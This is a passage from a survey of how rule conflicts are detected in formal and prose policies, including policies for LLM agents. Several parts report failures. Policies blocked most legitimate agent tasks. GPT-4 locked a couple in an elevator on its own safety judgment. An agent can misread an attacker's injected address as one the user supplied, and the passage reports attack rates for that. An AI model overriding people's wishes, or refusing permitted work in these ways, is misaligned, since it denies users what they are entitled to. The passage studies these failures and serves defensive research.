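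This method handles the cottage too, but it records the violation differently. A forbidden action can't appear in the same answer set as the prohibition against it, so once there is a fence, the prohibition remains only as a penalty on the answer set. A rule about fines would therefore have to refer directly to the fence and the cottage's location. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) also treats obligations as constraints and argues that programs should not draw further conclusions from them.

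AOPL avoids the paradox because it doesn't infer a duty to build a fence from a duty to build a white one. For the same reason, it can miss real conflicts. Suppose a policy forbids an officer to take command but requires the officer to lead the attack, which involves taking command. AOPL's checker finds no conflict because the two actions have different names. Cabalar and colleagues' language can represent the connection, but someone has to write a rule for it.

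The additional expressiveness need not make solving harder. Cabalar and colleagues translate their programs into ordinary ASP in linear time, and deciding whether a program has an answer set remains NP-complete if no rule has alternatives in its conclusion. In *deolingo*, Cabalar and Moar describe a working tool that uses this translation and can explain derived obligations in sentences the programmer has attached to the rules.

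### Duties with deadlines

An AOPL duty applies immediately, so a clash occurs in a single state. In Craven and colleagues' language, a duty has a start time and a deadline. In one of their examples, a device that connects to a wireless server must send a second identification within five minutes. If the device doesn't, the server must drop the connection within one second.

Suppose the policy also forbids devices to send identification during maintenance. If maintenance ends after three minutes, the device still has two minutes to comply, even though the duty and the prohibition overlapped at first. If maintenance lasts the whole five minutes, the device has no permitted way to fulfil the duty, and the server will disconnect it for failing to send identification.

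Craven and colleagues describe this kind of modality conflict as a duty for which the agent never has permission during the interval. Their formal definition is narrower, because it requires the policy to *deny* the action at every moment from the start until the deadline. A policy that is silent throughout, neither permitting nor denying the action, fits the description but not the definition. The agent could still fulfil the duty if the system carries out any action that is not denied. But if the system carries out only expressly permitted actions, the duty is impossible to fulfil and the formal test misses the conflict. A correct test must therefore account for how the system treats silence.

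The type of duty matters as well. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, distinguish three types:

- A *punctual* obligation requires the agent to act at once, as in AOPL.
- An *achievement* obligation requires the agent to meet a condition at least once before a deadline, as in the identification example.
- A *maintenance* obligation requires the agent to keep a condition true until a deadline.

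An agent may need only one permitted moment to fulfil an achievement obligation. But if it has to keep performing an action to maintain a condition, such as guarding a door, even a brief loss of permission makes the obligation impossible to fulfil.

Soldà and colleagues add time to Cabalar and colleagues' logic and keep the weaker axiom, so the logic still handles duties that arise from a violation. Deciding whether a set of its formulas can be satisfied is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the input. For a restricted version that still covers classical planning with duties, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows only polynomially.

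### Guaranteeing that a duty stays permitted

*Formally Ensuring the Permissibility of Obligations in Security and Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, 2013) uses a HIPAA case to explain why it matters whether a policy permits the duties it imposes. Cignet Health Center in Maryland was fined $1.3 million for 41 violations of a rule in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, that requires providers to give patients access to their records. If the rest of the policy had forbidden those disclosures, the policy would have been at fault. Existing compliance checkers could detect an unfulfilled duty, but not whether the policy would have allowed someone to fulfil it.

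Chowdhury defines a property of policies that rules out conflicts between duties and prohibitions in advance. An action is *weakly compliant* if it meets the policy's present requirements, and *strongly compliant* if it also leaves some way for everyone to fulfil their duties without breaking the policy. (AOPL uses both terms differently.) A policy has the *Δ-property* if every weakly compliant action is also strongly compliant, so no action it allows can create a duty that is impossible to fulfil without breaking the policy.

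No algorithm can decide for every policy whether it has this property. Chowdhury's proof uses policy rules to simulate an arbitrary computer program, then adds a duty that arises only if the program reaches a particular state and that the policy forbids anyone to fulfil. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a duty can arise could also tell whether any program reaches a given state, which no algorithm can do.

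Chowdhury developed a partly automated check for a restricted class of policies. It cuts the policy down to the rules relevant to a particular duty and uses a theorem that limits the search to small models. Chowdhury formalized all 84 HIPAA clauses on disclosure and verified that this interpretation of the privacy rule has the Δ-property. This is evidence that the method can handle a real law, though the result applies only to Chowdhury's reading of it.

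Keith Irwin, Ting Yu and William Winsborough had taken another approach for access control. They defined a property called *accountability*, which requires that everyone with a duty be authorized to fulfil it during the appropriate period. The system checks each action first and refuses any that would violate this property. In the military example, the system would stop a superior from ordering a captain to command a mission the captain had authorized. It might also refuse to remove an officer's access to a file that the officer must update the next day.

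Fulfilling one duty can create another, a possibility that earlier work on accountability assumed away. In Chowdhury's example, a sales assistant submits a purchase order, which obliges a clerk to issue a check. Issuing the check obliges a manager to review the order, and if the manager approves it, an accountant has to approve the check. To decide whether the assistant may submit the order, the system has to determine whether the clerk, manager and accountant will have the authorizations they need when their turn comes.

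With such chains, deciding accountability is NP-hard in the most general case. Chowdhury gives a procedure for some practical special cases, including finite chains and duties that repeat at regular intervals.

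## Which situations a check has to cover

A simple clash between a permission and a prohibition can depend on earlier events, as a chain of duties does. In the hospital example from Craven and colleagues, the two rules about reading a patient's record clash only if a nurse in training can become the patient's main carer. Inclezan's checker can't determine whether this is possible, because it doesn't test whether any sequence of events leads to the state it examines.

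Craven and colleagues analyse the policy together with a model of the system. Without that model, a checker reports clashes that never happen, and a policy author may weaken a good rule to remove such a clash. The analysis also has to include the policy's own effects, because the policy determines which actions go ahead, and those actions change the facts its rules depend on.

### Modelling change

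Craven and colleagues write their models in the Event Calculus, a logic that Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986 for working out what is true after a series of events. The modeller lists the fluents that hold at the start, the actions that make a fluent true ("initiates") and the actions that make it false ("terminates"). A few general rules then apply to every system. In simplified form, they are:

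```
holdsAt(F,T)   ← initially(F), not broken(F,0,T).
holdsAt(F,T)   ← do(A,Ts), initiates(A,F,Ts), Ts < T,
                 not broken(F,Ts,T).
broken(F,Ts,T) ← do(A,T1), terminates(A,F,T1), Ts < T1, T1 < T.
```

A fluent holds if it was true at the start, or if an earlier action made it true, and nothing has ended it since. (As printed, the rules have a small flaw. An action at time 0 can't end a fluent that holds at the start, because "broken" covers only later times.)

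The atom do(A,T) means that someone performs action A at time T. An action happens only if it is requested. The modeller can have the system carry out only the requests the policy permits, or every request the policy doesn't deny. The policy doesn't control other events, such as a patient's recovery.

A surgical example shows how much depends on these choices. One rule permits a doctor to cut a patient who is under anaesthetic, and another denies it if the patient's condition isn't serious. The rules clash over an anaesthetised patient who isn't seriously ill. A further rule permits the anaesthetist to drug a patient only if the condition *is* serious, and Craven and colleagues suggest that the clash might then never arise, given some further properties that they don't list. At least three seem necessary:

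- No patient who isn't seriously ill is under anaesthetic at the start.
- No patient's condition improves while the anaesthetic lasts.
- The system carries out only permitted requests. If it carried out everything the policy doesn't deny, the anaesthetist could drug anyone, because no rule forbids it.

### Searching backward from a clash

To find out whether a clash can happen, Craven and colleagues use *abduction*, which reasons from a result to circumstances that would produce it. Suppose the hospital's system refuses to appoint trainees as main carers, and that a nurse who enrols on a new course becomes a trainee. The search would go roughly as follows:

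1. Start from the clash: at some time T, the policy both permits and denies nurse n access to patient p's record.
2. Replace each verdict with its condition. At time T, n must be p's main carer and also a trainee.
3. Replace each condition with a way it could have come about, either by holding at the start or through an earlier event.
4. On reaching something that no rule explains, such as an initial fact, a request or an outside event, adopt it as a hypothesis if it is consistent with the hypotheses so far. Otherwise, go back and try another way.

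If n is already a trainee and then seeks an appointment, the system refuses the appointment and that branch fails. If n becomes the main carer and then enrols on a course, the branch succeeds, because the hospital's safeguard covers appointments but not enrolments. The search returns that sequence of events as a way around the safeguard. The search could also start from a state in which n is already both a carer and a trainee, unless the model rules this out.

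If every branch of the search fails, the clash can't occur in the modelled system. Craven and colleagues keep the language finite and restrict how permissions can depend on each other, so the search always ends.

Craven and colleagues tested the method with ASystem, a free program for abductive reasoning, on a virtual business meeting with eight people and two projects. Time ran in whole steps from 0 to 15. The program found, for example, that if Emil chairs the meeting and Morris is its administrator, the policy both permits and denies Emil's request to make Morris an ordinary attendee. It permits the request because the chair may assign roles, and denies it because nobody may be both an administrator and an ordinary attendee. The researchers left larger, real-world policies to future work.

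The printed test code also contains a mistake that could hide a clash. It calls the meeting okl_meeting when listing it and its agenda, but okl_meeting1 when giving the start time, attendees and documents. The rules about reading need one meeting with both an agenda and a start time, so they never permit anyone to read anything. A search for a clash over reading would find none, whatever the policy denied. The report also shows answers about voting for its sample query about permission to read.

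In *Policies, Norms and Actions*, Craven later criticised this work for mixing the policy's rules with the rules that determine which of them prevail, which often made it unclear how to write an exception. Craven's replacement uses C+, an action language whose descriptions define a transition diagram.

*Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Authorisation Policies* (Becker, 2009) uses AI planning to look for a sequence of actions that leads to a given situation in a finite domain. It also uses automated theorem proving, which can show that a property holds after every sequence, even in an infinite domain.

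### A reviewer with a late conflict of interest

Craven and colleagues credit a 2006 paper by Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies*, with showing them the need for a system model. That paper compares two policies for software that manages conference papers. Under one policy, reviewers may review the papers assigned to them, and those who have submitted a review may read the paper's scores. The other policy instead checks for a conflict of interest, both before the review and before the reviewer sees the scores.

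If a reviewer submits a review and the chair then learns that the reviewer has a conflict of interest, the first policy still lets the reviewer read the scores. Checking the rules alone does not reveal this leak, because it can occur only if the software lets conflicts change after the chair has assigned the papers.

Dougherty and colleagues model the software as a state machine, in which each state is a set of facts and each transition is an event. They add the policy's verdicts to every state, remove the transitions that the policy denies, and discard the states that become unreachable. If the policy is silent about a transition, the application's default applies. They then check whether any reachable state satisfies a condition such as "an author may read a paper's scores".

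The formal version of the first policy has its own conflict. It bars all authors from reading scores for any paper, but permits anyone who has reviewed a paper to read that paper's scores. A committee member who has also submitted a paper may therefore be both permitted and denied access. The method assumes that such conflicts don't occur, so someone has to check for them first.

A new rule can also make new states reachable. If a department adds a rule that permits something the system used to deny by default, users can bring about situations that the check of the original policy didn't cover. Dougherty and colleagues therefore warn against comparing parts of a policy separately when combining them could make new states reachable.

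### How many states there are

They prove that the time needed to test a fixed description grows only polynomially with the number of states and the number of objects. But a system with n true-or-false fluents can have up to 2^n states. With ten reviewers and 30 papers, just recording who has reviewed what takes 300 fluents, which allow about 10^90 combinations.

The ten-officer unit is smaller, but recording which officers authorized which of five missions still takes 50 fluents, which have about 1.1 × 10^15 combinations of values. A computer that checked a million combinations per second would need about 36 years. With another 50 fluents for orders to take command, it would need about 4 × 10^16 years. Domain laws can reduce the number of combinations considerably. For example, if exactly one officer authorizes each mission, only 100,000 authorization records are possible.

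A checker doesn't have to list the states, however. If rule conditions mention only fluents, it can describe the fault as a logical formula and have a solver look for a state that fits:

| Fault | What must be true in the state | Example: taking command |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | the conditions of a strict permission and a strict prohibition both hold | colonel and authorized |
| Ambiguity | the conditions of two opposed defaults both hold, and no strict rule or preference blocks either | colonel and authorized |
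| Gap | for every rule about the action, the condition fails or a preference disables the rule | neither colonel nor authorized |

The state must also obey the domain laws. Each search is then a satisfiability problem, the kind that Cedar's analysis passes to a solver.

Contradictions are the easiest to find. Without domain laws, two AOPL conditions can hold together unless one contains a literal and the other its negation, so a program can quickly compare all pairs of rules. Only domain laws can make this search hard. Gaps are hard to find even without domain laws, because the solver has to find a state in which every rule's condition fails. One can write any standard satisfiability problem in this form, with one rule for each clause, so finding a gap is NP-complete.

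Contradictions are harder to find if conditions can mention permissions, as in the rule that lets officers appoint a deputy if they may take command. The state alone then doesn't determine which rules apply. To show that a policy is inconsistent, a checker has to find a state and show that every candidate answer set for that state fails. This problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP, because unranked defaults can represent free choices and strict rules can impose any constraint on those choices.

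Craven and colleagues avoid the extra difficulty by ordering all permissions and duties and letting each depend only on those earlier in the order at the same moment. Every history then has a single result, which a computer can find in polynomial time. As stated, this requirement would exclude one of their examples, in which Alice may create a document unless the policy denies that action. The example is harmless because the denial doesn't depend on the permission.

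Checking histories takes still more computation. If any of the ten officers can authorize any of the five missions at each of 15 steps, there are about 3 × 10^25 possible sequences. A backward search can skip most of them because it considers only events that could help produce the clash. However, Craven and colleagues point out that their language can still express NP-hard problems.

### Rules with deadlines

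When rules have deadlines, a clash can depend on how much time has passed. SLEEC, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, is a rule language for robots and other systems that deal with people. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use these two rules for a care robot, the second of which is artificial:

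```
when SupportCalled then OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
  then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

Suppose someone calls support at minute 1, so the robot has until minute 41 to open the curtain. If a request comes at minute 5, the ban ends at minute 35 and the robot still has six minutes. If the request comes at minute 11 and the curtain is still closed, the ban lasts until minute 41 and the robot has to break a rule. The curtain and the user's clothing can be the same in both cases, so checking only the current facts would miss the difference.

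Feng and colleagues check for five kinds of fault by searching for whole histories that satisfy a formula. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for nine systems, among them a forest-protection agent and a hospital triage system. The check took less than a minute per system and found these faults:

| Fault | Meaning | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | triggering the rule always leads to a violation | 0 |
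| Situational conflict | triggering the rule in some situations makes a violation unavoidable | 20 |
| Redundancy | other rules already imply this one | 8 |
| Over-restriction | the rules prevent something the system is meant to do | 2 |
| Insufficiency | the rules allow something the stakeholders want to prevent | 38 |

The total is 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62 and its table of repairs gives 63. The abstract's figure may come from subtracting six false alarms that the results already exclude. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports only 40 issues for 233 rules. The exact count is uncertain, but the writers had already reviewed and agreed on the rules in a meeting, so all the figures suggest that faults survive careful reading. That review may also explain why there were no vacuous conflicts.

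Each situational conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions the system could measure. This makes such conflicts hard for people to spot, but it also means a diagnosis can be short. Kolyakov and colleagues cut the number of measurements in their conflict reports from 15 or 21 to three. In a test, all four participants resolved problems faster with the new version, though each person worked on different cases with each version.

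To find every situational conflict, the solver would have to look for situations in which every possible continuation breaks a rule. Feng and colleagues search for a simpler pattern, in which bans cover all the time left for a required action. Every conflict found this way is real, but conflicts that don't fit the pattern can remain even when the tool finds no fault and produces what the paper calls a proof of correctness.

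Over-restriction and insufficiency can occur without any contradiction. In one example, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It can obey both rules, but it can't also stay with the user for 30 minutes after the fall. The solver can detect this only if someone has written down that the robot should stay. More than half of the 68 faults were insufficiencies, which the tool could find only because the stakeholders had listed their concerns. The tool also raised six false alarms because the stakeholders had described a concern too broadly.

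*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts between rules before testing for insufficiency or over-restriction. If the rules conflict in some situation, no history that includes it obeys them all. A search for harm among the histories that obey the rules would therefore skip that situation and could wrongly report that the rules prevent the harm.

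The rule writers who produced these results co-wrote the paper, so they had a stake in the method, though they were separate from the group that developed the tool. They repaired the faults mostly by adding rules (60% of changes) or refining them (23%).

### A smaller world to check

An AI assistant that reads e-mail and web pages can encounter far more situations than a care robot. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem manageable by reducing each situation to a fixed set of *records*, each with a limited range of values. The records cover, for example, whether an action sends data outside, whether the user's task authorizes it, and whether a recipient's address came from the user or from untrusted content. Policy rules can refer only to these records.

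Before deployment, a language model drafts rules and a solver called Z3 tests them against safety requirements. For each requirement, Z3 looks for a permitted combination of record values and a decision that together follow the policy but violate the requirement. If it finds one, the rules need revision. Once it finds none for any requirement, an administrator can approve the policy. A simple program then applies the rules to each tool call while the agent runs.

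Zhang and colleagues list 64 types of record and 19 rules, but don't give the number of possible combinations or the solving time. Twenty of the basic records are yes-or-no facts, which alone allow about a million combinations, few enough for a computer to test one by one.

The guarantee covers only the requirements that someone wrote and assumes that the records are right. A language model fills in some of those records, including where an argument came from. If the model labels an attacker's address as one that the user supplied, the program will apply a verified rule to a false record.

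The team tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require agents to follow some outside instructions while ignoring malicious ones. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, the results were:

| Policy | AgentDyn: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
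| Developed on the same benchmark | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Developed on the other benchmark | 10.0% | 0% | 22.4% | 0% |

The policies blocked almost all attacks but also blocked most legitimate work on tasks unlike those used to develop them. Z3's safety check did not guard against this, because a policy that denies everything can satisfy any requirement that only forbids harmful actions.

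### When the model is wrong

A search by any of these methods covers only what is in the model. If the hospital's model left out enrolment on courses, the search would prove that no trainee can be a main carer in the model, but would not establish this for the real hospital.

Dougherty and colleagues recommend that a finite model allow *at least* everything the real system can do. Extra possibilities may then cause false alarms, but the search won't miss a real clash. ActGov's check works this way, because Z3 covers every allowed combination of records, whether or not an agent could ever produce it. False alarms are less of a burden if the tool describes the events behind each one. Craven and colleagues let the designer decide whether a sequence of events is too unlikely to matter.

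A generous model, which lets a robot do things it can't really do or do them faster than it can, is safe for finding forbidden situations. It isn't safe for showing that the robot can comply, because the search may find a way to obey the rules that the robot can't carry out. The SLEEC checks described so far examine the rules without a model of the robot's abilities, so they could accept a duty to protect four merchant vessels at once, although the ship in Jones and colleagues' simulation can reach only one in time.

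SLEEC's developers also have a tool that tests the robot's design against the rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of ALMI, a robot that assists elderly and disabled people at home. In the example, its designers have accidentally made it finish its current task before responding to an emergency, and the tool produces a sequence of events in which this delay breaks a rule. According to the paper, other tools can then generate the robot's code from the corrected design. This reduces the risk that the code differs from the design, but the model of the home and its residents could still be wrong.

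Making the system model more generous does not help if it leaves out a fact that nobody thought to include. The best protection is to rely on the model as little as possible. A policy author can first look for clashes in every state that the domain laws allow, whether or not events could lead there, and then use the model to decide which ones are urgent. Even a clash that the model rules out may be worth fixing if the repair is easy. If the hospital later starts appointing trainees as main carers, the clash will become real even though the policy has not changed.

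## Rules written in ordinary language

Most agents built on language models have no formal policy. A company writes its rules in prose and puts them in the model's instructions, and the model interprets them for each request. Checking such a policy for consistency requires first translating it into a formal language, and the translation may be wrong.

### Why leave the rules in prose

The wording of a rule often hints at its purpose, and a formal condition can lose that purpose. In one version of the customer-service benchmark that FORGE ran on, a shop lets customers exchange an item for a different option of the same product, such as another colour. If a customer received a broken chair and wanted an identical one, a shop assistant would probably replace it, because the rule can't be meant to leave people with broken furniture. A formal condition requiring the new item to differ from the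 old one would block the exchange.

Lawmakers sometimes leave wording open on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that broad standards can adapt to cases nobody foresaw, and that people can agree more easily on wording that can be read in several ways. But legal systems also limit how freely readers can interpret such wording, through precedent, appeals and agencies that turn vague statutes into detailed regulations. AI developers have few comparable safeguards.

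He and colleagues show what can happen without them. They had GPT-4 control an elevator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. After the model was told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby. It locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. Later, under the same rules, it weighed the harms differently and let them out, on the grounds that holding them any longer might do more harm than good.

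The other argument for prose is that a model can learn from corrections, so nobody has to rewrite a formal rule each time the policy turns out to be wrong.

### Learning from a developer's corrections

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *PolicyBank*. They distinguish the *specified policy*, which the written rules express, from the *required policy*, which the organization wants. Each permits or denies every action in every state, and a *policy gap* exists wherever the two differ. Inclezan's checker reports a different kind of gap, where no rule applies. A policy that clearly permits or denies every action can still have policy gaps, because some of those decisions are wrong.

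Choi and colleagues found three kinds in the benchmark:

- Unclear scope: an airline's travel insurance covers cancellations for "health or weather reasons", but the airline means these only as examples of unforeseen circumstances.
- A missing exception: the shop's exchange rule doesn't mention defective items.
- A false condition: the airline's rule offers compensation to passengers who complain about a delay *and* want to change or cancel their flight, although the airline wants to compensate the others too.

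To find these gaps, they looked at which of the 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks four leading models consistently failed, and picked out the failures caused by the written policy. They then wrote three variations of each affected task: a simpler one, one with a different customer and a more complicated one. This produced 21 airline variations and 9 shop variations, so the whole test is based on ten original tasks.

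PolicyBank is a set of notes about what the agent can do with its tools. Each note covers when an action applies, what the agent must verify, who is eligible and how to proceed. The agent looks up notes during a conversation. After each task, a developer reports whether the agent passed and normally explains what it should have done. A second model reads this feedback and the transcript, then adds a note, revises one or makes no change.

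With Gemini 3 Pro as the airline agent, the results on the variations were:

| Help for the agent | Passed on one attempt | Passed on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| PolicyBank, feedback is only pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| PolicyBank, feedback includes explanations | 74% | 48% |
| Clarifications of the policy written by people | 90% | 87% |

The paper reports that PolicyBank closes up to 82% of the gap to the human clarifications, based on single attempts. When all four attempts must pass, the figure is 55%. Other combinations started higher. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 30% to 72% on the airline variations and from 47% to 78% on the shop variations, where Gemini rose from 31% to 83%.

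The order of the tasks helped PolicyBank, because the variations came straight after the original task, when the developer had just explained the mistake. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can apply a correction to similar cases, but not that it can discover a policy gap by itself. The required policy is also partly a matter of definition, because it comes from the benchmark's answer key, which contradicted the written rules in these tasks. Benchmark maintainers would normally treat that as an error in the key, but Choi and colleagues treated the key as what the company wants.

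The agent can also overcorrect. After learning that insurance covers more than health and weather, it approved a voluntary cancellation that the airline would not have covered, and it needed another correction to learn which cancellations were covered. With a Cedar policy, the author could have used a solver to list the requests whose outcomes would change before releasing the new version, but no such comparison exists for notes in prose.

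These results also weaken the argument from purpose. The broken chair is one of the tasks that all four models consistently failed. An agent can use a rule's purpose only if it looks for it, and here the models mostly followed the literal wording, which gave the same result as a formal condition would have.

### A perfect check of the wrong rule

Once the policy is translated, a separate engine can enforce it and a solver can check it, but both work only with the translation. For example, the ranked version of the military policy is consistent and categorical, yet it lets colonels command missions they had no part in authorizing. The original sentences don't address that case.

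Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's translation of a policy into FORGE's rules is not guaranteed to be correct. They recommend testing the translation for *coverage* and *faithfulness* before anyone uses it. Coverage requires every relevant requirement in the text to have at least one formal rule. Faithfulness requires the text to justify every formal rule. The colonel's rule passes the coverage test because the sentence about colonels has a rule. It should fail the faithfulness test because it permits more than the sentence does. But the person or model applying the faithfulness test could misread the sentence in the same way the translator did, and so miss the error.

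When a language model drafts Cedar rules from an English description in Amazon's AgentCore, the automated analysis can catch a rule that never applies. But if the description limits refunds to $100 and the draft limits them to $1,000, the rule has no internal error, and only comparing it with the description would show the mistake.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock add such a comparison in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026). One model drafts Cedar rules, Cedar's own tools check them for errors and conflicts, and another model judges whether they match the text. The drafting model gets the objections and tries again. They used this process on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Other researchers had written the policy and coded 23 of its rules by hand.

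Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs, counted how many the new rules would block, and interpret the high count as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones. In 259 of the runs on ordinary tasks, the agent tried to change a record, and the rules blocked 253 of them (98%). Some of the blocks may well be right, since the two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient and get confirmation before it changes anything. But a policy that forbade all changes would have blocked 100%, so the count doesn't show that the translation is accurate.

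A better test would compare the translation with a reference policy that people trust. Most organizations have no such policy, so a person has to review the draft. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a way to make this review easier. A language model only fills in a fixed form for each sentence, and ordinary code builds the policy from the forms. Each rule keeps a link to its source sentence, much like the text facts in Inclezan's checker. A model then translates each rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence, and a person reviews the rules that look wrong.

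In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) found that language models explain policies fluently but can't reason precisely about what those policies allow. Their tool computes the set of requests a policy permits, has a language model simplify the description of that set, and rejects the simplified version if it differs too much from the computed set. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task.

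### From a sentence about car windows to a duty

Most of these translators produce rules that permit or deny a request. Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a system for in-car assistants that also turns sentences into duties. One rule requires the assistant, when it turns on the air conditioning, to "automatically close all windows if they are open more than 20%".

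A language model translates the policy once, at the start of a conversation, and the system reuses the result. The formal version of the window rule contains the following parts:

- the trigger, which is turning on the air conditioning;
- the tool that reads the window positions;
- the test, which is whether a window's position exceeds 20;
- the action the assistant then owes, which is to set that window's position to 0.

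Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's 100%, and the two rear windows 0% and 10%. The assistant drafts a reply that only turns on the air conditioning. Before any command runs, the system works out what state the draft would leave the car in. Two windows would still be more than 20% open, so it returns the draft with the two missing commands, ready to copy. If the draft had also opened every window to 50%, the system would have required the assistant to close all four. If the window positions haven't been read yet, the system holds back the air conditioning until the assistant reads them, rather than treating unread windows as closed.

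Unlike an engine that only answers requests, this system can detect that an action is missing. But it checks for a missing action only after one of the assistant's own commands has triggered the rule. It would not check the circuit agent's duty to sound a buzzer when a technician walks in, because no command triggers that duty. The system also stops after a fixed number of revisions and, in the published procedure, releases the last one without checking it again.

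Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition with 30 hidden tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant. Each task had three attempts:

| | With the system | Organizers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Tasks solved all three times | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Tokens per attempt | 362,000 | 82,000 |
| Time per turn | 19.2 s | 3.2 s |

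The gain is a single task on the main measure, which counts tasks solved all three times. The scores also reflect 25 other checks and a second model that reviews uncertain findings, so they don't isolate the effect of translating the policy. The system did worst on tasks with ambiguous requests. Code can verify that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked.

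### Comparing several translations

The window rule is ambiguous. It could mean that the assistant must close each window that is more than 20% open, or that it must close all the windows if any of them is more than 20% open. The translation uses the narrower reading. If an assistant used the broader one and closed the rear window that is 10% open, the system would flag this as an unnecessary action, even though the rule's wording allows it.

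Translating the sentence several times could reveal the ambiguity. If one translation uses the narrow reading and another the broad one, a solver can look for a situation where they give different results, such as the rear window at 10%. The policy's author then only has to decide whether that window should close.

The comparison has to be logical because the text of a translation can vary without changing its meaning. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), a translator for the policy language Rego, can produce different but valid code from the same rule on two runs. Comparing the code line by line would raise many false alarms.

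Amazon uses logical comparison in a public service called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, which tests whether a chatbot's answers agree with a company's policy. Its developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, published the first version of their paper in 2025. ARc translates the policy into logic once, and experts can then correct it, partly by reviewing example cases that a solver generates from the rules. The repeated translation comes later, when a customer asks a question:

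1. Three language models each translate the question and the chatbot's answer into logic.
2. A solver counts how many of the translations support each claim.
3. By default, all three must support it. If they don't, ARc reports an ambiguous translation, with two versions and a situation in which they differ.
4. If they do, the solver checks whether the claim follows from the policy.

An and colleagues tested this on 563 questions and answers, each three times, using policies that no expert had corrected:

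| | One translation | Three translations that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 1,131 | 317 | 169 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 558 | 27 | 10 |
| Share of accepted answers that were wrong | 7.8% | 5.6% |

Requiring agreement among three models removed 17 wrong acceptances but also 148 correct ones. The paper emphasizes a rise in "soundness" from 98.4% to 99.4%, but defines soundness as the share of all decisions that aren't wrong acceptances, so a system that rejected every answer would score 100%. The accuracy of accepted answers improved modestly, because the models can all make the same mistake.

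The team also studied an airline's refund policy. Under one sentence, passengers may get a refund if departure is "delayed by at least 5 hours", but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who flew anyway. Only the airline can answer that. Another fault came from the translation. The policy starts with a general rule that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The translator made both the general rule and the exceptions strict, so they contradicted each other, as happens in a word-for-word translation of the military policy. Correcting the formal policy took several hours. On 62 test cases, the corrections raised the share of correct answers that ARc accepted from 25% to 45.5% and reduced the number of wrongly accepted answers from two to none. Only about a third of the test cases were new to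 the people who made the corrections.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies a similar comparison to the rules themselves. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The researchers tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code. At first, the two versions were equivalent for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the code.

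When the versions differed, a model judged which step had gone wrong and repaired it, up to three times. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, the share of equivalent pairs rose to about 85% for both codes. But on the traffic rules, Claude blamed the original translation in only 25% of its diagnoses. In the rest, it changed the English version or the second translation, which raises the rate of agreement without improving the original translation, the one people would use. If Claude's diagnoses were right, most of the disagreements on the traffic rules did not come from errors in the original translation.

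Agreement between two translations of a rule is some evidence that they are correct. A separate model compared each original rule with its English reconstruction and flagged pairs that seemed unrelated or contradictory. Across all methods tested, it flagged 16% of the rules with equivalent translations and 28% of the others. However, the flagging model is unreliable on legal text, and the researchers had no correct translations to compare with. They also point out that a rule passes the equivalence check if both translations omit the same condition.

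### Comparing judgments

Researchers can also skip the translation and compare what models do in particular cases. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) does this for model specifications, the long prose documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. The researchers took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests for which an assistant can't fully satisfy both values. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

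Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. More than 70,000 of the 300,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

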